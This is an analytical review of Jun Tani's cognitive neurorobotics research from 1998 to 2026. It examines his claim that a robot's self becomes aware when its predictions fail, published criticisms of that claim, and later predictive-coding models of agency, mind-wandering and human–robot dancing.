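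In *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, Tani and the philosopher Jeff White (2020) tried to say more about how error leads to awareness. They argue that the self becomes an object of consciousness because the effort of reducing the error is "accompanied by" a focused awareness of the gap between what the robot routinely does and what the situation demands. For a program, though, this effort consists of repeated calculations that adjust some numbers until the error falls. A sceptic can still ask why awareness should accompany those calculations.

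### How much of the awareness did Tani build in?

Tani described the predictability measure as a type of "awareness", and he used it in his arbitration rule to make the robot look at objects for longer when predictions were poor. So when he says that the system's attention turns to the conflict in the unsteady phase, he is partly describing a rule he wrote.

The word "awareness" also changes meaning between the two parts of the paper. The predictability measure operates all the time and registers both success and failure, so if having it counts as awareness, the robot is aware in both phases. The concluding argument, however, limits awareness to the unsteady phase. The first step of that argument has a related weakness. Nothing interrupts the robot's driving when predictions succeed, but the software still compares prediction with perception at every landmark. An error of zero is still a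 result of that comparison, so a perfect match doesn't mean that the distinction has gone away.

Tani did not program when the robot's predictions would fail, yet in trials 1 and 2 they began to fail in a room it had already learned. This result meets his own standard that an experiment must turn up something the builder did not have in mind. It also supports the part of the fourth claim that concerns discontinuity: if failed prediction brings awareness, then awareness will come and go without any outside cause. The result does not test whether failed prediction brings awareness.

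### Published doubts

Researchers who study the self in robots have worried about how anyone could check such a claim. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, review ways of measuring the minimal self, Shaun Gallagher's term for the immediate experience of being a self, apart from any life story. Psychologists can ask people what they feel, although the answers may be biased. With current robots, the only judgement comes from an experimenter's interpretation of the machine's internal states. Georgie and her colleagues single out Tani's statement that the self becomes aware in the unsteady phase. They praise his model but consider such statements "prone to criticisms about their objective validity".

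Georgie and colleagues argue that Tani has no measurement independent of his own reading of the dynamics, though they do not claim he is wrong. They favour tests that researchers already use on people, such as tests of sensory attenuation, the tendency to feel a touch less strongly when it is self-produced. In a robotic counterpart, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained a humanoid to predict how its own arm movements would look. Its prediction errors were larger when a person moved in front of it than when it watched only itself.

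In that result, a low error marks what belongs to the robot and a high error marks somebody else, whereas Tani associates self-awareness with high error. The two views are compatible if having a sense of self is different from attending to it. Tani and White make this distinction, arguing that the minimal self is implicit while predictions succeed and becomes an object of consciousness when they fail. An experimenter would then need one test for the implicit self and another for the moment when the robot notices it, and the 1998 experiment contains neither.

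Behavioural tests also have limits. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible dummy hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the dummy is theirs. They also judge their real hand to be closer to the dummy than it is. Hinz and colleagues produced a similar drift in a robot's estimate of its arm position. But Georgie and colleagues point out that, in the human subjects of that study, the size of the drift did not correlate with how strongly people reported the illusion. A robot can therefore reproduce the measurable effect without this showing whether it feels anything.

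Cognitive scientists also distinguish between building a self and understanding the human one. Different mechanisms can produce the same outward pattern, so a robot that alternates between smooth and troubled phases need not do so for the same reasons as people. Tani's robot drifted largely because it could not steer while looking at objects, whereas people can usually walk and look at the same time. If human self-awareness also comes and goes, it probably has a different cause, and the robot is little help in finding it.

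### Tani's defence

Tani anticipated some of this in 1998. He concedes that descriptions of the self from the constructivist side may never be more than metaphorical. He ends by calling his account "just one of many possible interpretations" and hopes that phenomenologists and experimenters will improve it. These concessions protect him from the charge that he claimed to have built a conscious robot. They also make his account hard to refute, since a metaphor can fit well or badly but can't be false.

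He was much bolder two decades later. White and Tani (2017), in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches*, the last of three linked essays, defend what they call "formal consciousness". They contrast it with simulated consciousness, which aims only at convincing behaviour. A formally conscious system must meet three conditions:

- It reconciles its intentions with perceived reality as it moves between relatively stable and unstable states.
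- It develops a "private language", meaning internal states whose significance comes from its own experience, and can then generalise these into common terms.
- It shares a world of objects with other agents, which gives those common terms their footing.

White and Tani use this idea to answer the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. They reply that their robots predict what will happen and learn from the difference between prediction and outcome, rather than matching incoming symbols to outgoing ones by a fixed table. They also object to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form an irreducible whole, because they hold that consciousness appears when integration breaks down. Finally, they argue that reducing prediction error is not enough by itself for consciousness,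 because a system that eliminated all error would be at one with its world and conscious of nothing.

This position is coherent, and it explains why Tani insists on instability when many other theorists emphasise successful prediction. However, it does not fill the gap in the 1998 argument. White and Tani reject convincing behaviour, verbal reports and brain-like activity patterns as proof of consciousness, because a "zombie" could have any of them without experience. A sceptic can raise the same objection to movement between stable and unstable states. Near the end of the essay, White and Tani suggest that people fail to recognise consciousness in such robots because they shrink from the conflict in which their own consciousness originates. This suggestion concerns the critics' motives and does not answer their objection. The 1998 robot would also struggle to meet the second condition, since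 it had nobody to share terms with.

Tani and White revisited the question in 2020 and gave a more useful answer. They acknowledge that the validity of such models remains open, and propose comparing a model's behaviour with findings from phenomenology, neuroscience and psychiatry. Researchers can also deliberately "break" a network and see whether it then resembles people with schizophrenia or autism. Tani and White prefer physical robots to simulations because a simulated network can become tuned to a narrow range of conditions over thousands of trials, then fail on a physical robot, where conditions are noisier.

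A comparison with a disorder has an advantage over one with Heidegger's carpenter because it can fail. If damage to the network produced nothing like the human condition, that would count against the model. Testing the 1998 account in the same way would require a prediction about people, such as that they report more self-awareness shortly after an unexpected error in a practised task than while the task is going well. Psychologists could test that without settling whether any robot is conscious.

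## How the idea recurs in Tani's later work

Tani applied his 1998 claim, that a self becomes aware when its predictions fail, to later robots with different networks. In 2009 he reinterpreted the navigation experiment alongside two newer ones and matched each with a kind of self. The navigation robot illustrated the "minimal self", a term he took from Gallagher. A humanoid that imitated people illustrated the social self. A robot arm that revised its plans illustrated the self-referential self, which can represent its own experience.

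The new label for the navigation robot, "minimal self", fits only loosely, because Gallagher's minimal self is part of every experience, whether or not the person notices it, while the self-awareness in the 1998 paper comes and goes. In 2009, Tani resolved this by saying that the momentary self exists while expectation and world form a unity, and that it is noticed only when the unity breaks.

### Errors that change the prediction

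In the 1998 robot, an error weakened the influence of top-down predictions, but the network that produced them didn't learn until the next sleep. The humanoid's network, which Tani called a recurrent neural network with parametric biases, could revise its predictions within moments. The parametric biases are a few extra units that work like r in the logistic map. Changing their values changes the network's attractor, and so the movement it generates, while the weights stay the same.

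During training, the network learns one set of weights for all the movements and a separate set of parametric-bias values for each. The weights are then fixed. When the robot watches a person, the network predicts where the person's hands will go next and compares this with what the camera detects. It traces any error back through the last few steps and shifts the parametric biases in the direction that would have reduced it. The new values determine both the next prediction and the robot's own movement.

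Tani describes a Sony humanoid that learned four cyclic arm movements this way, tracking coloured balls in the experimenter's hands. Whenever the experimenter switched to another learned movement, the error rose, the parametric biases jumped to new values and the robot followed. Tani suggests that "self-consciousness" might arise at the jump. The supposed episode of awareness was therefore much shorter than in 1998, when an unsteady phase could last for whole journeys.

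Five people who didn't know which movements the robot had learned then replaced the experimenter. Each had an hour to find as many movements as possible that they and the robot could perform in synchrony. Most eventually found all four, but with difficulty. If they only followed the robot, their unpredictable movements disturbed its parametric biases and the two rarely settled into a shared pattern. If they kept to a movement of their own, the robot could follow only if it had learned that movement. They began to take turns with the robot, following it when it seemed close to their movement and starting something new when it did not.

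In interviews afterwards, most of the five participants said they had occasionally felt that the robot had its own "will". They felt this in the middle of the session. At first they could predict almost nothing, and by the end they could make the robot switch movements as they liked. Tani concludes that people perceive a self in others when they can predict part of their behaviour but not all of it.

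In 1998, Tani claimed that the navigation robot's failed predictions made it aware of itself. Here he claims instead that a person's partly failed predictions lead that person to see a self in the robot. This is easier to test, because people can say what they felt. But five interviews are weak evidence, and Tani describes no comparison with a robot that changed its movements at random. Without one, it is hard to know whether the mutual adjustment mattered or whether any partly predictable machine would have given the same impression.

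### Cutting movement into units

For the self-referential self, Tani added a second network above the first. The lower network controlled a robot arm with four joints, and a camera tracked the positions of the object and the arm's tip. A teacher guided the arm through seven task sequences made from seven basic movements, such as approaching the object, pushing it or returning to the home position. The data did not mark where one movement ended and the next began.

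The lower network found most of these boundaries because the sequences branched. After approaching the object, for example, the arm might push it or return to its home position, and the network could not predict which. The resulting error shifted the parametric biases, and the higher network learned to predict when they would shift and to what values. It could therefore handle "approach" or "push" as a unit and put the units in order. However, the units were sharp partly because Tani had built in a pressure that drove each parametric-bias value towards 0 or 1.

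He then taught the higher network two tasks. If the object was in the centre, the arm was to repeatedly approach it and return home. If the object was on the left, the arm was to move to the centre, trace a C shape and go home. During the first task, the experimenter moved the object to the left. In Tani's example, the arm took 20 steps to begin the second task. During those steps, its plan alternated between the two tasks and its movements became irregular. Over five repetitions with identical settings, the transition took between 10 and more than 30 steps. Once, the arm knocked the object off the table, which ended the trial.

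Tani argues that a genuine self-referential self could appear in this conflict between plan and perception. He thinks a fixed list of movement units would not be enough, because the system must also keep revising how it applies them. He calls the state "critical" and compares it with the navigation robot's breakdowns. But the wide variation appeared only within a limited range of one parameter, k, which sets the balance between the higher network's predictions and sensory evidence. The experimenter chooses k by hand, so this is not self-organised criticality, even if the arm was highly sensitive to small disturbances.

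### Where the present ends

Tani connects the arm's movement units with Edmund Husserl's account of time. Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, held that the experienced present has some duration. Someone who hears the notes "Do Mi So" still has an impression of "Do" while hearing "Mi", and already anticipates "So". Husserl called the impression retention and the anticipation protention. Tani finds both in a recurrent network, whose context units keep information about the recent past while its outputs predict the next step.

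Husserl's account leaves open where the present ends and how a fading impression becomes an event that a person can later recall. Tani uses prediction error to explain both. A listener hears "Do Mi So" as one smooth phrase but cannot predict "Re Fa La" from it, so the present ends between the two phrases. In the arm, the same kind of error creates a unit that the higher network can store and reuse. Tani adds that recall from such units loses the detail that made the original experience unique.

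Prediction failure has a larger role in Tani's later work than it had in 1998, because it now divides experience into events as well as making the self aware. But if someone knows a long song by heart and makes no prediction errors while listening to it, this account implies that the whole song is a single present. That seems wrong, since the beginning of even a familiar song is over by the time the last verse comes. Tani's account explains how people divide up what they remember better than it explains how long the present lasts.

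### The same idea in the language of free energy

In the 2010s Tani began to describe his robots in terms of predictive coding, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and revises its beliefs to reduce the error. Predictive coding is part of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's broader theory, the free energy principle. Friston holds that living things maintain themselves by minimising a quantity called free energy. This quantity increases both when a belief explains sensory input badly and when it departs from the organism's prior expectations.

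Tani and White point out that Tani developed the parametric-bias network independently of Friston. Its training objective, the sum of squared prediction error and the squared size of the parametric biases, equals free energy under some simplifying assumptions about probability. Describing the older robots in terms of free energy therefore left their mechanism unchanged, but it connected them to Friston's theory of the brain.

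Tani's emphasis on instability also came to stand out more. If an organism always reduces its errors, it is not obvious why a steady phase should ever end. Tani and White answer, as Tani had in 1998, that having a body keeps unsettling the system. They give the example of a humanoid robot that had learned to push a ball from side to side and to grasp, lift and drop it. While the robot was pushing the ball, one bounce went too far and the ball rolled to the centre. The error changed the parametric biases, and the robot began to grasp and lift. Tani and White see in this the same alternation between unconscious and conscious phases as in the 1998 robot. They call the conscious episode "minimal self-consciousness", citing both the 1998 paper and Tani's 2016 book *Exploring Robotic Minds*.

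In *Accounting for the Minimal Self and the Narrative Self*, Tani (2019) applies the claim to a network that predicted the next image in videos of people moving. The network had learned six movements. When the person in the video switched movements, the prediction error rose sharply, then fell within 10 steps as the network inferred the new intention. Tani argues that the robot "should become aware of the gap" when its predictions fail in this way. However, this experiment used only the visual part of the network, which made predictions without moving a body. In 1998 Tani had attributed the self's instability to embodiment, but here the predictions failed because another person decided to switch movements.

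Tani discusses the narrative self, Gallagher's term for the self of a life story, using a simulated humanoid that learned 27 sequences, each combining three of nine arm movements. The fast lower layers of its network learned each movement as a limit cycle, and the slow higher layers switched them from one cycle to the next. Tani regards the higher layers' description of the sequence as experience that the system has turned into an object, and therefore as the beginning of a story in episodes.

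Tani and White add that inconsistent experience makes such units possible. A robot that always meets A, B and C in that order learns one long block. If it also meets A-B-A and A-C-B, it has to separate the three, and can then combine them in ways it has never experienced. Yamabico, for instance, planned and followed a route it had never taken while exploring. Tani and White compare this with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's view that people tell stories to reconcile contradictions in their lives. They accept that a narrative self needs language, but the evidence for language in these robots is limited to one that learned to connect commands such as "push blue" with movements. A robot that can recombine movements has one ability that storytelling requires, but none of these robots told a story about itself.

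### Agency and the weight of expectations

Tani's next network, the predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network (PV-RNN), represents its internal states as probabilities. A setting called the meta-prior, *w*, determines how heavily free energy penalises departures from learned expectations. In *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition*, Ohata and Tani (2020) used simulated imitation to study how this penalty affects the sense of agency, which they define as agreement between the intended and actual outcomes of an action.

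The sense of agency is strongest when predictions succeed, so it belongs to the smooth phase rather than to the breakdowns that interested Tani in 1998. Ohata and Tani found that an agent with a tighter penalty (a higher w) tended to follow its partner by adjusting its own intention. This is surprising given the group's later work, in which a high w makes a network keep its learned expectations. A higher w therefore does not always make a robot less adaptable, perhaps because a loosely regulated network can absorb a mismatch without revising its intention, while a tightly regulated one has to change the intention itself. Tani also lists a 2025 article with Ohata on the subject, *Characterizing the sense of agency in human–robot interaction*.

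### A model of mind-wandering

In these agency simulations, the researchers chose w. In *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani (2025) instead made w depend on the network's recent errors. They trained a PV-RNN on sequences that switched randomly among four cyclic patterns, then fixed its weights and showed it one pattern repeatedly.

With w at 0.01, the network followed the input closely and its average error fell. As the average approached a lower threshold of 0.15, w became likely to jump to 100. The network then largely ignored the input and ran through the other patterns it had learned, which Oyama and colleagues compare to mind-wandering. The error grew, and near an upper threshold of 0.40, w was likely to drop back, so that the network followed the input again. Mind-wandering began about 1.8 times per 1,000 steps.

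The simulation showed the alternation without a body or any learning during the test, the two factors to which Tani had attributed the navigation robot's instability in the 1998 experiment. A switching rule and a network that had learned changeable patterns were enough to produce the alternation. The navigation robot's phases may still have had a different cause, but the result makes it more important to know how much that robot's arbitration rule contributed to them.

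The claim about awareness changed too. In 1998 the unsteady phase as a whole was the conscious one. But people often start to wander without noticing and become aware of it only when they return to the task, so Oyama and colleagues speculate that awareness comes when the accumulated error passes a "consciousness threshold" at the moment of return. On this view, a large error can go unnoticed for some time. Psychologists disagree about whether people wander once before they notice or drift in and out several times. Oyama and colleagues say that a low threshold would fit the first view and a high threshold the second, so the threshold does not yet provide a test of the theory.

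They also propose adding a network to predict the average error. Awareness would then arise when the actual error differs too much from the predicted one, so a robot that predicted a large error could make one without becoming aware of it. They have not built this version.

### The 2026 robots

In *Shall We Dance?* (2026), Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara present a robot that dances hand in hand with a person. Its network represents each movement as a limit cycle. If the person pushes towards a different movement, the resulting error drives the network's internal state from one cycle to the other, and the resistance at the hands disappears. This sequence of harmony, conflict and renewed harmony resembles the 1998 account, but the paper describes only what the human partner feels and does not attribute a self to the robot.

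Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, put the mind-wandering mechanism into a humanoid called Torobo, whose arms a person could push and guide. The network minimises

F = sum over time of [squared reconstruction error + w × KL divergence].

The reconstruction error is the difference between what the robot sensed and the network's best account of it afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much that account differs from the network's earlier prediction, and is zero if the two match.

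The averages from the first of the three tasks roughly show what w does. The network tends to select the option with the lower F.

| | Stay near expectations | Move towards the senses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.0287 | 0.0094 |
| KL divergence, both layers | 0.0204 | 0.2708 |
| F per step with w = 1 | 0.0491 | 0.2802 |
| F per step with w = 0.01 | 0.0289 | 0.0121 |

The higher w is, the less the network revises its predictions to match sensory input, and the more prediction error remains.

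The average error over the last 100 steps determines the chance of a switch. In the first two tasks, the probability of going from high to low w at any step was

1 / (1 + e^(−(average error − 0.040) / 0.005)).

This gives 12 per cent at an average error of 0.030, 50 per cent at 0.040 and 88 per cent at 0.050. A second formula, with a much lower threshold, makes a return to high w more likely as the error falls.

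Under the 1998 arbitration rule, too, rising error weakened the influence of learned expectations, and falling error restored it. The systems differ in most other respects.

| | 1998 navigation robot | 2025 simulation | 2026 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that matters | Failed landmark predictions | Mismatch left after the network revises its account | Same as 2025 |
| Effect of rising error | Weaker top-down signal, longer looks | w drops from 100 to 0.01 | w drops from 1 to 0.01 or 0.001 |
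| Type of change | Mostly gradual | Random switch between two values | Same as 2025 |
| Learning during the test | Between journeys | None | None |
| Claim about awareness | The self becomes aware in the unsteady phase | Speculation about an error threshold | None |

The difference in the first row matters because a network can account for a person's recent movement and still be wrong about what comes next. Oyama and colleagues found this in the third task, where the person moved the robot's arms freely.

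In all three tasks, prediction errors were smaller when w was low. The robot also resisted its partner less. In the first task, the excess torque in its joints averaged 3.57 newton-metres with low w and 6.86 with high w. In the 1998 robot, by contrast, the response to error tended to cause more errors.

Oyama and colleagues interpret all this cautiously. They call the two settings computational regimes rather than "categorical cognitive states", and say that high w is not equivalent to mind-wandering. They write that extending the model to imagination or dreaming would produce hypotheses about computation, not claims about conscious experience. They also say that the switching policy is predefined. The network's errors trigger changes in w, but the researchers chose w's two values and the thresholds after looking at preliminary runs.

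The benefits of switching remain uncertain for a related reason. High error ends each period of high w, so by design these periods include the build-up of error. This timing may account for some of the difference between the regimes. Oyama and colleagues say that they still need to compare the robot with one whose w stays fixed. Tani's 1998 experiment also lacks such a comparison.
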